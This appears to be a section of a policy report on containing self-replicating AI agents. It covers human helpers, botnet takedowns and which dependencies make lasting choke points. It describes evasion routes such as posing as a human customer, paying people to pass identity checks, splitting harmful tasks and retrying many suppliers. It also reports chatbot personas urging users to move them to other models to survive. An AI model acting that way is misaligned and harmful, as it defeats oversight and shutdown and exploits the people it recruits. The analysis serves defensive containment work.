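COAI Research proposes a public record of every copy an agent makes, limits on the money and computing power that one family of agents may control, and human review once a family passes certain thresholds. It also suggests giving regulators the power to shut agents down, though it considers this very risky for a free society. The public record would be especially valuable for containment because it would show a population's growth while the population was still small.

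A rogue agent has no reason to register, so registration schemes depend on sellers refusing unregistered agents. But a hosting company often cannot tell an agent from a person or an ordinary program, and an agent could pose as a human customer. Checks that apply only to customers who admit to being agents would burden the honest ones and miss the rest. Checks would be harder to avoid if sellers asked every buyer of large amounts of computing power to name a responsible person, including buyers who claim to be human.

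## People who help, knowingly or not

An agent that has to name a responsible person can look for someone willing to take that role. People can supply things that software has trouble getting by itself: a legal identity, a bank account, physical work, start-up money, and an audience that wants the agent to continue. In the OpenLife trial, for example, people had to open the agents' accounts.

| Role | What the person can supply | What the person gains |
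|---|---|---|
| Sponsor who releases an agent on purpose | The first server, savings and a verified account | Profit, attention or the success of a cause |
| Paid helper | An errand, an account or an identity | A fee |
| Deceived helper | The same, without knowing what it is for | A fee, or nothing |
| Admirer of a persona | Access to a model, publicity and political support | Company and a sense of purpose |

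### Sponsors

A sponsor matters most at the start, when an agent has no money, accounts or history. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that people may help at any stage because an agent persuades or pays them, or because they believe in the project. eggsyntax cites the creator of Automaton as a believer, and reports that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, tried without success to explain why the project was a bad idea. One writer on AI policy describes meeting other people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release groups of self-supporting agents. Some see this as performance art, and others believe software can never be dangerous.

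A sponsor can keep unprofitable agents running for a while. At $30 per agent per day, as in the earlier example, $100,000 would run 100 agents for about 33 days even if they earned nothing. Even if every copy is removed, a sponsor who is still free and willing can start again with the same files and a better idea of what went wrong.

Sponsors should be easier to deter than most other helpers because they know what they are doing. They may also leave evidence, such as the account used to pay for the first server. But prosecutors can act only if the release itself, or something the agents did afterwards, broke a law.

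### Hiring people through RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people. An agent or a person posts a task with a price, a place and the proof required. People apply, the poster chooses one, and the site holds the payment until the poster approves the work. An agent can do all this through software connections without opening the website. In December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

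Most of the customers appear to be people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 tasks publicly listed on 31 May, nearly all on RentAHuman. The poster was labelled "human" on 87% of the tasks and an agent or bot on 9%, but users or the site choose these labels and outsiders can't verify them. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also told Pérez Colomé (2026, *Hire a human*) that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

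Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, looked instead at how each listing had reached the site. Of 303 listings on view on 20 February, 99 had arrived through software connections, but all 99 posters were labelled "human", so workers could not tell whether a person or an agent was hiring them. People can use these connections too, so the figure doesn't show that agents posted a third of the tasks on their own initiative.

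Pérez Colomé describes a man in Budapest who was paid $70 to hold a sign saying an AI had hired him, although the customer was a Hungarian artist testing the site. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, for a listing that gave no reason. A WIRED reporter offered his services for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

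Much less work gets done than the listings suggest. By the time YeckehZaare collected the 779 tasks, their posters had cancelled 404 of them. In the February data, 35 of the 37 tasks marked "completed" had no hired worker listed. One of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as the listing required and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid.

The listings show that an agent could advertise for the things it finds hardest to get. Mehta and Deshkumar found offers of $12 to $15 for each new email and phone account, with places for up to 100 workers. Another poster offered $60 an hour for someone to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's professional profile. A request for help with one-time login codes attracted 79 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think people were behind at least some of the abuse and used the software connections to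 save themselves work.

### Helpers who don't know what they are helping

A worker on such a site sees the task but not its purpose. Seven of the February listings came from an automated system called GroundAssist, which asked people to phone a public library and send their findings to a web address. Software then appears to have processed the answers without anyone reading them. The task may have been harmless, but the callers could not have known if it wasn't.

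An agent could also divide a harmful job so that each part looks innocent. One person might open an account and another might speak on the phone as its owner, neither knowing about the other. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that marketplaces need filters that check for combinations of steps that look harmless individually. A marketplace would have difficulty detecting these combinations if the agent hired each person through a different marketplace.

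A request for identity documents might not make workers suspicious either, because legitimate customers have made such requests normal. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of tasks asked for something that identified the worker, and 24% asked the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account.

An agent's own user can also be deceived into helping. If the agent uses its user's hosting account to copy itself, as in eggsyntax's example, the user may keep paying for the copy for months because the charge is too small to notice.

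### Money mules

A money mule receives money in an account in their own name and passes it on for somebody else, usually for a share. Some mules know the money is stolen, while others think they have found a job processing payments. An identity check when the account opens doesn't stop a mule, because the customer is a real person with real documents. The bank is more likely to find the mule later, when a victim reports a payment and the bank traces it.

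One of the February listings offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform. Mehta and Deshkumar call this textbook recruitment of money mules. The listing attracted 35 applications, though nobody knows how many applicants would have handed over a working account. Other listings offered $3 to $5 to people who would register with cryptocurrency and financial platforms through a referral link and complete the identity check. The models RepliBench tested in early 2025 all failed such a check, but an agent with a few dollars may be able to pay a person to complete it.

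A mule's daily cost to an agent depends on how long the account lasts. If the agent that spends $30 a day paid $150 for an account and used it for 30 days, its costs would rise to $35 a day. If the bank closed the account after three days, they would rise to $80 a day. A bank that closes accounts quickly can therefore make mules too expensive for a poor agent, even if new mules are always available.

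Larger operations use professional money launderers, who are probably harder to replace. In October 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two Russians whom it accuses of laundering cryptocurrency earned by North Korean IT workers. Each allegedly handled about $3.5 million, one of them in less than two years (Greig 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). An agent paying $150 per account would be buying a much smaller service from people who are much easier to find.

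### Laptop farms

North Korean IT workers have faced much the same problem as an AI agent, since they can do paid work online but cannot use their own identities to get it. Over the past eight years they have taken remote jobs at American companies under stolen or purchased names. The employer sends a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. A helper in the United States receives the laptop, connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. A home with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

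Christina Chapman, who ran one of these farms, also filled in identity forms for the workers. According to Fortune (2025), she charged them $176,850, and a court ordered her to pay the same amount. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to help workers get jobs at more than 100 companies. The scheme brought in more than $5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Two US citizens get combined 16 years in prison* reports that the helpers earned $600,000, roughly 12% of that amount.

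Other helpers sold identities. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes how Oleksandr Didenko stole Americans' identities and sold them to North Koreans, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies. He received a five-year sentence and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

Laptop farms are easy to search once investigators know about them, because the equipment is in somebody's home. A suspicious employer also knows where it sent the laptop. Federal agents raided Chapman's home in 2023. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas between 21 and 25 September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies.

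Prosecution has not ended the supply of helpers. In May 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* announced the seventh and eighth laptop hosts to be sentenced in five months. Four months later, agents searched more than 40 homes in one state. Some of those hosts may have started before the earlier sentences, so the raids don't show how quickly new helpers replace old ones. Researchers quoted in iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* expect the latest disruption to be brief.

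An agent may need less from its helpers than the North Koreans did. It could rent a server in a helper's name without anyone receiving a laptop, so investigators would have no equipment to seize. They would still have the name on the account, but that name might belong to a victim of identity theft.

### People who spread a persona

Some people help without being paid. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes users who came to believe that a character in their chatbot had awakened and then spent months promoting it. Lopez found them by reading through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites, without using AI to search for or record cases.

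In a typical case, the user had been talking to GPT-4o, came to believe in April 2025 that it had awakened, and introduced its persona on Reddit in May. Over the following weeks, long statements written by the persona replaced the account's posts about the user's earlier interests. Many users set up a forum or website for their persona. They also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files that define one persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a similar kind of persona.

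The personas often encouraged their users to move them to another company's model, and sometimes guided them through the process. The user supplied the new account, so a persona could continue after losing one provider. On 7 August, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model the personas ran on. Users campaigned for its return, and the company restored it within days.

Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the search can't show how common it was or what share of users came to harm. But it does give a rough timeline, with almost no cases before January 2025, a sharp rise at the start of April and a clear decline in August. Lopez judged that most of the personas harmed their users by reinforcing false beliefs, but also found harmless friendships and considered psychosis the exception. Many users felt hopeful and believed they were among the first in a new era.

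One critic objected in the comments that users who think they are helping a sentient being in trouble are misguided altruists, not victims of a parasite. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host means well. Either way, fines would be a poor way to deter people who believe they are doing good and take no payment for it.

### Whether a persona has aims

Lopez sees the persona as the part that acts, and the model mainly as what it runs on. The essay considers whether the personas want ordinary things such as friendship and continuity, spread by accident, or are preparing for a takeover. Lopez thinks it most likely that they spread mostly by accident and are not malicious themselves.

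Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* (2026) that what spreads is a pattern of information, not the persona itself. The pattern can live in both people and models, and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona may sincerely want peaceful company and still belong to a pattern that survives because it makes people post online. If Douglas is right, asking a persona about its intentions reveals little about how far the pattern will spread or how much harm it will do.

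Douglas expects the harm to users to depend on how a persona spreads. A persona that relies on one long relationship loses the person it depends on if the user breaks down, but one that spreads through public posts needs the user only while the posts are being written, so it can do more damage and still spread.

A commenter on Douglas's essay offered a simpler explanation. Training had rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual conversation because some users enjoyed it, and new cases largely stopped once the model was gone. If personas could move easily between models, the loss of GPT-4o should have mattered less.

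Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a spiral persona could be another of these characters. It might have aims the way a character in a story does, even if nothing else in the model has those aims.

These explanations predict different responses to a block. A persona that can plan might look for a way around it at once. A pattern under selection would adapt over months, as variants that happened to escape the block became more common. A habit that came from one model's training would end with that model, and the decline after August 2025 fits this explanation best. Douglas predicted that distinct variants would appear by late 2026, each suited to its own way of spreading, and said that continued uniformity would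 count against the theory. But selection will have little effect if few new cases arise.

### Controls on helpers

**Warnings** can help people who don't know they are helping an AI. Lopez reports that users most often lost faith in a persona after it told an obvious lie, so some of them respond to evidence. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that RentAHuman tell workers when software has posted a task and warn them about risky types of work. A warning does little for workers who already suspect the truth but need the money.

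**Marketplace rules** can remove the most obvious abusive listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules to catch things such as requests to create accounts or to continue the conversation on another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of which the researchers had judged abusive. This overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after classifying the same listings. They also acknowledge that posters could get past the rules by rewording their requests.

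Such rules would be less effective on RentAHuman because agents could turn to ordinary freelance websites instead. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier studies in which about 30% of jobs on one of these sites, Freelancer.com, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts. RentAHuman's competitors seem to offer agents less of an alternative. When YeckehZaare checked two of them in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

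**Liability for operators** would make whoever starts an agent pay for the harm it does. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or developer who connected them to the site, so there is often someone to hold responsible. Liability would give operators good reason to limit an agent's spending, keep track of its copies and make sure that somebody could stop them.

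The law has not settled who is liable when an agent gives a worker unlawful or dangerous instructions, a question raised in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. With a self-replicating agent, a court might also have to decide whether the operator is liable for a copy made several generations later that has rewritten its own files and runs on a stranger's account. Heavy liability could tempt operators to keep quiet about an agent they have lost control of. Lower penalties for prompt reporting would reduce that temptation.

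**Prosecution** works best against people who know they are breaking the law and help on a large scale. One of the Wangs received nine years and the other seven years and eight months, and their removal affected jobs at more than 100 companies. The two hosts sentenced in May received 18 months each. Prosecution does not deter people who don't know they are helping with a crime.

**Changes to models** are the most promising control on personas. Douglas suggests adjusting how much models remember and how readily they take on characters users describe, and keeping text about spirals out of training data. Douglas also warns against removing all personality from models, and thinks training them to deny having a persona could backfire. Developers can change only models they still control, and Lopez expects existing personas to survive on open-weight models.

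### Whether people are a durable choke point

People are a good choke point in some ways. A helper has one legal identity and usually a home address, and can't copy or rewrite themselves after an arrest. A prison sentence for one helper can also deter others, which deleting one copy of an agent doesn't do. Some helpers support many workers at once, as the Wangs did, so removing them does more damage than removing a typical host.

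An agent may need only one person to say yes. Suppose 35 people were willing to help, as many as applied to sell a financial account, and warnings and the threat of prosecution gave each a 90% chance of being put off. There would still be a 97% chance that at least one remained. If the chance of being put off were 99%, that figure would be about 30%. RentAHuman has hundreds of thousands of profiles and low prices, which suggests that many agents could afford to keep asking.

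Recruiting people is also risky for the agent, because any of them might report it. If each helper had an independent 5% chance of becoming suspicious and telling the authorities, the chance of at least one report would be about 40% for an agent with ten helpers and over 99% for a population with 100. Helpers may therefore be more useful for detecting a growing population than for stopping a single agent. They could give investigators messages, payment details and account names that help them find other copies, if they know whom to tell and don't expect to be punished.

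## What botnet takedowns show about lasting control

Police and security companies have been trying to shut down large botnets since long before AI agents could copy themselves. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that somebody controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Its operators may use it to send spam, steal passwords or launch distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Many operators also rent the machines to other criminals.

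A traditional botnet depends on a command server, which sends instructions to the infected machines. A hosting company supplies the server, and a domain name lets the machines find it even if its address changes. The operators maintain the software and infect new machines. A machine that can't reach the server stays infected but gets no new instructions.

### Conficker: blocking domain names

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected machine used the date to calculate 250 new domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could reach the machines by registering any one of these names, so defenders had to block all 250. But every machine did the same calculation, so researchers who had worked it out knew the names in advance.

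Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the domain names before the worm's operators could register them. The group relied mostly on voluntary cooperation rather than court orders. The effort lasted nearly a year, according to ICANN (2010), which coordinates the internet's domain names. Microsoft also offered a $250,000 reward.

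The author soon responded with a new version, in early 2009, that calculated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk). Each machine tried 500 of them. Even if the group had blocked 99.9% of the names, each machine would have had about a 40% chance of trying at least one of the 50 unblocked names that day. The new version also let infected machines exchange data directly. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* reports that another variant became active on already infected machines in April, while the blocking continued. The direct links had probably given the author another way to reach those machines.

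The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reviews the campaign against Conficker. The working group considered its biggest success to be keeping Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure to be not cleaning the infected computers, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. It also never identified the author. Millions of machines were still infected in January 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011).

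Someone therefore had to keep blocking new domain names for as long as those machines remained infected.

### Emotet and StealC: seizing servers

Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers in the year before its takedown and installed other criminals' software on them. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over several hundred of its servers. German police then used the captured servers to send infected machines an update that deleted the malware in April. Unlike the Conficker group, the police could remove the malware because the infected machines accepted updates from whoever controlled the servers.

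Emotet returned in November, about ten months after the takedown, when machines infected with TrickBot, a different botnet's malware, began installing it. The cleanup had removed Emotet from the machines it had previously infected, but at least some of its operators were still free, and they could rebuild using machines infected with TrickBot.

Police have acted twice against StealC, a program for stealing passwords that its makers rent to other criminals. In June 2026, Europol and national police froze money and servers belonging to StealC and two similar services (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Less than five months later, StealC was again among the targets of an operation, this time involving nine countries (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The first operation had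 not put StealC out of business, though we can't tell from the second how far it had recovered.

The benefit of seizing servers depends on how quickly the botnet recovers and how often defenders can repeat the seizure. A botnet that takes ten months to recover would be out of action 83% of the time if defenders seized its servers once a year. If it recovered in two days, even a seizure every 30 days would keep it out of action only 7% of the time.

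### GameOver Zeus and Sality: no central server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass orders and updates directly to one another, so there is no central server to seize. Each machine keeps a list of others it can contact. In a technique called sinkholing, defenders can add their own machines to the network and get the infected ones to replace the addresses on their lists until only the defenders' addresses remain.

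GameOver Zeus, which stole bank logins, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers by 2014. That year the FBI, police in more than ten other countries and several security companies disrupted it. A US court allowed the FBI to redirect infected machines to a substitute server. About six weeks later a new version appeared without the original's peer-to-peer network, but it stayed much smaller. Prosecutors charged the man they believed ran it, and years later he was still free.

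Sality, active since at least 2003, lasted much longer before American, Bulgarian, Hungarian and Romanian authorities disrupted it on 31 August 2026, together with the security company CrowdStrike and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that the operation cut off more than 15,000 infected computers. CrowdStrike had to work out in detail how Sality's software operated, and one of its researchers called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes Sality's long survival to its peer-to-peer design.

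The infected machines still need cleaning, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*. It is too early to know whether the operators will find another way to reach them.

### Kimwolf: back within days

Kimwolf grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, in October 2025. By January 2026 it had infected more than two million devices, according to the security start-up Synthient (Krebs on Security, 2026). About two-thirds were Android television boxes with no built-in security. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* gives a total of 1.8 million. Nobody can count such devices exactly, because home internet addresses change and people switch their boxes off.

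Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. A flaw in these services let Kimwolf's operators reach other devices in the same homes. The largest service, IPIDEA, advertised more than 100 million connections.

The first takedowns had little lasting effect. QiAnXin XLab observed that unknown parties disabled Kimwolf's command domains at least three times. The operators then began using the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on a blockchain, which is harder to take down than an ordinary domain. One attack on the command servers removed nearly all the botnet's working machines but did not make new devices any harder to infect. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, then watched Kimwolf grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

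Closing the route into people's homes did more damage to Kimwolf. On 17 December 2025, Brundage warned 11 proxy providers about the flaw. IPIDEA appears to have fixed it that month, and Google took action against IPIDEA's network in January. Dozens of providers eventually made similar repairs. Krebs credits these repairs with helping to break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces (*Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, 2026).

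The operators also harmed their own botnet. In February, Krebs on Security reported that they had tried to connect 700,000 infected devices to I2P, an anonymity network of 15,000 to 20,000 devices, as a backup way to send commands. This overwhelmed I2P. At about the same time, they lost more than 600,000 infected devices through another mistake. Brundage thought the operators had driven away some of their more competent developers.

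On 19 March, US investigators used warrants to seize domains and virtual servers belonging to four botnets, Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators at the same time, and the department thanked 20 companies and nonprofits for their help. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man accused of running Kimwolf, Krebs on Security reported. He faces charges in Canada and the United States.

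### Whether the attacks stopped

Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from DDoS attacks, counted 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. The number rose sixfold in the quarter after the March seizures, when a lasting fall should have shown up. Cloudflare thinks the third-quarter drop may be due to the action against the four botnets.

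The May arrest fits the timing of the drop better than the March seizures do, but three quarterly figures are too few to separate their effects. The figures also include attacks by other botnets. Krebs on Security reported in March that several had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices, so removing one botnet can leave more machines for its rivals.

A broader campaign against DDoS-for-hire services may have reduced attacks for a few months, but it did not keep them down. In the spring of 2026, 21 countries took part in Operation PowerOFF, which shut down 53 domains, targeted more than 75,000 users and led to four arrests. Attack traffic peaked in April and then declined. But in the third quarter, Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks, 57% more than the average for the first two quarters. Most were short and small, as attacks from these services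 tend to be.

### Which takedowns lasted

| Botnet | Reported size | What defenders attacked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions of computers | Domain names | Author mostly kept out, but millions of machines still infected two years later |
| Emotet | Over 1.6 million computers | Servers, then the malware itself | Back after about ten months |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Peer-to-peer links and domain names | Smaller version after about six weeks |
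| Sality | Over 15,000 computers cut off | Peer-to-peer links and domain names | Too early to judge |
| Kimwolf, early takedowns | About 2 million devices | Command domains and servers | Back within days in one case |
| Kimwolf, from December 2025 | About 2 million devices | Its route into homes, then servers and suspected operators | Broke into smaller pieces, while rivals copied it |

These cases suggest that seizing servers mainly delays a botnet's return. What makes a takedown last is less clear. The usual explanations are arresting the operators, cleaning the infected machines and cutting the supply of vulnerable devices, but at least one case is evidence against each.

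Arrests would probably have helped against Emotet, whose operators rebuilt it. But GameOver Zeus never regained its former size, even though its suspected leader was still free. Other people can also take over the business an arrested operator leaves behind. The proxy service 911S5 closed in 2022, and the United States later sanctioned its alleged creators and had one of them arrested. Brundage and another researcher believe that IPIDEA, the service Kimwolf spread through, is the second or third reincarnation of 911S5.

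The police had to deal with Emotet again even after cleaning the infected machines, because its operators could get more machines. Without cleaning machines or arresting anyone, defenders mostly kept Conficker's author from controlling the computers it had infected. But they had to repeat their work every day, which few companies would do indefinitely for a less famous threat.

Cutting the supply of vulnerable devices is arguably the most lasting measure, because it affects every botnet that uses them. In November 2026, Google cut ties with Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, after concluding that it had infected more than 1.3 million television boxes with malware. Google also fixed the weakness that had let Videostrong install the malware when a customer first switched on the box. Experts involved expected the operation to cut off access to more than 10 million other infected devices.

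Even this leaves other sources of machines, because Videostrong's criminal customers had other ways to distribute their malware and people will keep using boxes they have already bought. After a similar operation against the proxy company NetNut, Krebs on Security quoted a statement that lasting disruption would require action against "several interconnected providers".

### What carries over to AI agents

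Machines in an ordinary botnet can't plan for themselves, so a takedown that isolates them makes most of them useless to the operators. The script that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's machines couldn't plan for itself either. But a weight-copying agent brings its planner to each new host. Cutting the links between its copies might stop them from sharing discoveries, but each copy could keep working and look for new hosts.

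A file-copying agent is closer to a traditional botnet, with the model provider in place of the command server. Closing the agent's account could stop many copies at once but, like seizing a server, it would work only until the agent found a replacement.

Arrests are also less useful against agents that can repair their own software. Kimwolf's operators had to design each new control channel themselves, and their botnet suffered when they lost good developers. Each copy of a capable agent can do this development work itself. Arresting the person who released the agent would remove that person's money and accounts, but the copies could continue to adapt. If an agent released itself, there might be nobody to arrest.

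Self-repair can also go wrong, as it did when Kimwolf lost 600,000 devices. If agents send every change to all copies at once, one bad update could disable them all. Testing changes on a few copies first would reduce that risk but slow the agents' response to a takedown.

Copies that have rewritten themselves in different ways may be harder to remove. German police could remove Emotet with one update because all the machines took updates from the same servers and ran similar software. Agents might have no shared update system, and a removal tool that worked on one copy could fail on another. Sinkholing would face the same problem, although copies that exchange messages still need some way to recognise each other, which defenders could try to imitate.

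Agents with large models cannot rebuild after a takedown as quickly as Kimwolf did. Ordinary malware is small enough to reach a cheap device in seconds, and the device can run it immediately. Sending a 20-gigabyte model to two million machines would take 40 petabytes of data, about a quarter of the attack traffic Cloudflare reported for April, the peak month. Anthropic's researchers expect each copy on home devices to take a day or more. If a takedown left 1,000 copies and their number doubled every day, they would need 11 days to reach two million, compared with a couple of days for Kimwolf.

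A takedown can also do more financial damage to an agent that pays its own expenses than to a botnet. A botnet's operators can leave infected machines idle at almost no cost, because the machines' owners pay for the electricity. An agent that rents its server and model has to keep paying for them during the interruption. A two-day interruption would hardly matter to an agent with a month's savings, but one as long as Emotet's would last many times longer than the savings could cover.

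The legal powers that police used against botnets would work against some agents too. A warrant can cover a rented server or a domain whether a person or an agent is using it, as long as the court has jurisdiction over the company that controls it. Police would have more trouble stopping an agent that moved between countries faster than they could get new warrants. The Kimwolf investigators had court approval and foreign partners when they acted in March, but the botnet had been spreading since October.

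Action against ordinary botnets could also make it harder for agents to find machines. Kimwolf's operators sold access to infected devices, and an agent with some money could buy it without breaking into anything. An agent able to break in could use the same insecure television boxes that Kimwolf did. Making new boxes secure would reduce the supply of machines for both botnets and agents, even if nobody could recognise the agents.

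## Which dependencies last as points of control

No dependency is a good choke point for every kind of agent. A model provider can stop a file-copying agent by closing its account, but an agent that carries its own weights has no such account. The table below compares the dependencies for each kind of replicator, using the tests for a lasting drug target (whether the agent needs the thing, whether it can find a substitute, and whether lawful users could do without it). It also shows how few parties control each supply and how easily they can see an agent using it. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.

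| What the agent needs | Can it do without? | Can it find a substitute? | How few control it? | How visible is its use? | What would blocking cost lawful users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model (file-copying agent) | No, its files can't plan without a model | Yes, but few models are as strong | A few developers hold the weights | High, the provider can read every request | Little, if the provider closes the right account |
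| Open-weight model that a company runs (file-copying agent) | Only if it runs a model itself | Easily, many companies run the same models | Many companies | High, each company can read the requests | Little, if the company closes the right account |
| Its own weights (weight-copying agent) | No, but it carries them | Easily, other copies and public repositories have them | Nobody, once the weights are public | Low between servers, higher between homes | Much, honest users download the same models |
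| Small rented server (file-copying agent) | Yes, it can use a free or hijacked one | Easily, from about $5 a month | Many hosting companies | Low, it looks like an ordinary web application | Much, a search for frequent model calls flags ordinary applications |
| Rented graphics processors (weight-copying agent) | Yes, if it can hijack some | With difficulty for a very large model, easily for a small one | Fewer companies, especially for large orders | High for large orders, low for one machine | Little, if only large customers face checks |
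| Hijacked machines (mainly weight-copying agents) | Yes, if it can pay rent | Easily for home devices, less so for powerful servers | Millions of owners, but fewer manufacturers and internet providers | Low for owners, higher for internet providers | Little for patching, more for quarantine, which can cut off a household |
| Money (any agent that buys things) | Yes, if it steals what it needs | Partly, it can swap stablecoins for Bitcoin | Few for cards and stablecoins, nobody for Bitcoin | High, banks or a public ledger record payments | Little for one frozen address, more for blocking a type of purchase |
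| Human helpers (file-copying and weight-copying agents) | Often, once it has accounts | Easily, many people offer cheap services online | Nobody, though marketplaces can screen listings | Medium, any helper might report it | Little for warnings, more for identity checks |
| People who spread it (persona) | No, every copy needs a person | Easily, new users can replace old ones | Nobody controls the users, but a developer can withdraw a closed model | High, they post in public | Some, other users may like the same model |

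Agents that copy their own files but use closed models are the easiest to stop, because every request they send to the model goes to one of a few companies that can read it. Checks on large orders of graphics processors are also promising, because they would affect few new customers.

The hardest agent to stop would carry a small model and break into the machines it used, so it would not need a provider, a payment system or human helpers. Defenders would have to patch machines, secure new ones or watch for unusual uploads. The experiments so far used deliberately weak targets, so nobody knows how well such an agent would work outside a laboratory.

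The party that can detect an agent often has little reason to stop it. An internet provider, for example, may notice a television box uploading a model but gains little by cutting off the household. This kind of choke point works only if somebody pays the provider to act or fines it for failing to.

Money and helpers are more useful for finding agents than for stopping them. Investigators who traced a payment or heard from a helper who became suspicious would still need a hosting company or model provider to shut the copies down.

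These ratings are judgements. The ratings for substitutes will go out of date fastest, because closed models and large machines become easier to replace each time a smaller model becomes good enough to run an agent.

### Strong models and independence

An agent that uses the strongest models usually has the fewest suppliers to choose from. Only the developer, or a company it has authorised, can run a closed model. An agent with a small open-weight model can run it on a single machine, but makes more mistakes and probably earns less. Large open-weight models fall in between, because many companies run them but an agent would need expensive hardware to run one itself.

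A weaker model limits an agent more in some tasks than in others. Renting a server doesn't get much harder from year to year, so a model that can do it today probably still can later. Competing with lawful agents, or hiding from defenders who use the strongest models, gets harder as those models improve. Closed-model providers are therefore likely to lose the power to prevent replication before they lose the power to limit what the most capable agents can do.

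A weaker agent can have a higher reproduction number than a stronger one, meaning that each copy starts more new copies on average. As an invented example, suppose an agent on a closed model starts a copy every 5 days and its provider finds each copy after 10 days, so its reproduction number (R) is 2. A weaker agent on a small open model might take 20 days to start a copy but last 60 days, which gives an R of 3. If the provider learned to find copies in 4 days, the stronger agent's R would fall to 0.8, while the weaker agent's would stay at 3.

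Driving agents off closed models is still worthwhile if the harm an agent does depends mainly on its ability. But it reduces that harm only while closed models are clearly better than the open ones an agent could use instead. Each release of a stronger open-weight model permanently raises what an independent agent can do, because nobody can recall the weights.

Stolen weights would give an agent both strength and independence. It would still need many processors to run a very large model, so checks on large processor orders would matter most in that case. An agent can also gain some strength and independence by running an open model for most of its work and sending a closed model only harmless-looking questions.

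Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues in *On the Loose* (September 2026) that banning open-weight models would not prevent independent agents. Ball thinks there is a plausible case for more open models, because people could use them to defend themselves. That case is strongest for defenders who can't send private data to a model provider. Other defenders can already use closed models, and most agents would lose access to those models if the providers caught the agents using them.

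The cost of running a model limits every agent, whichever model it uses. Ball calls this the only constraint on replication that comes from the technology itself, and expects that people will have to create most of the others.

### How many suppliers have to refuse

If a share r of suppliers refuses an agent and each application is independent, the chance that at least one of n applications succeeds is

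1 − rⁿ

An agent that applies ten times succeeds about 65% of the time when 90% of suppliers refuse, and about 10% of the time when 99% refuse. Raising the share that refuse from 90% to 99% cuts the number of suppliers that would accept the agent by a factor of ten.

An agent can overcome a high refusal rate by applying many times. Even if 99% of suppliers refused, an agent that made 100 applications would have about a 63% chance of at least one acceptance. The share of suppliers that must refuse therefore depends on how many applications a copy can make before somebody removes it.

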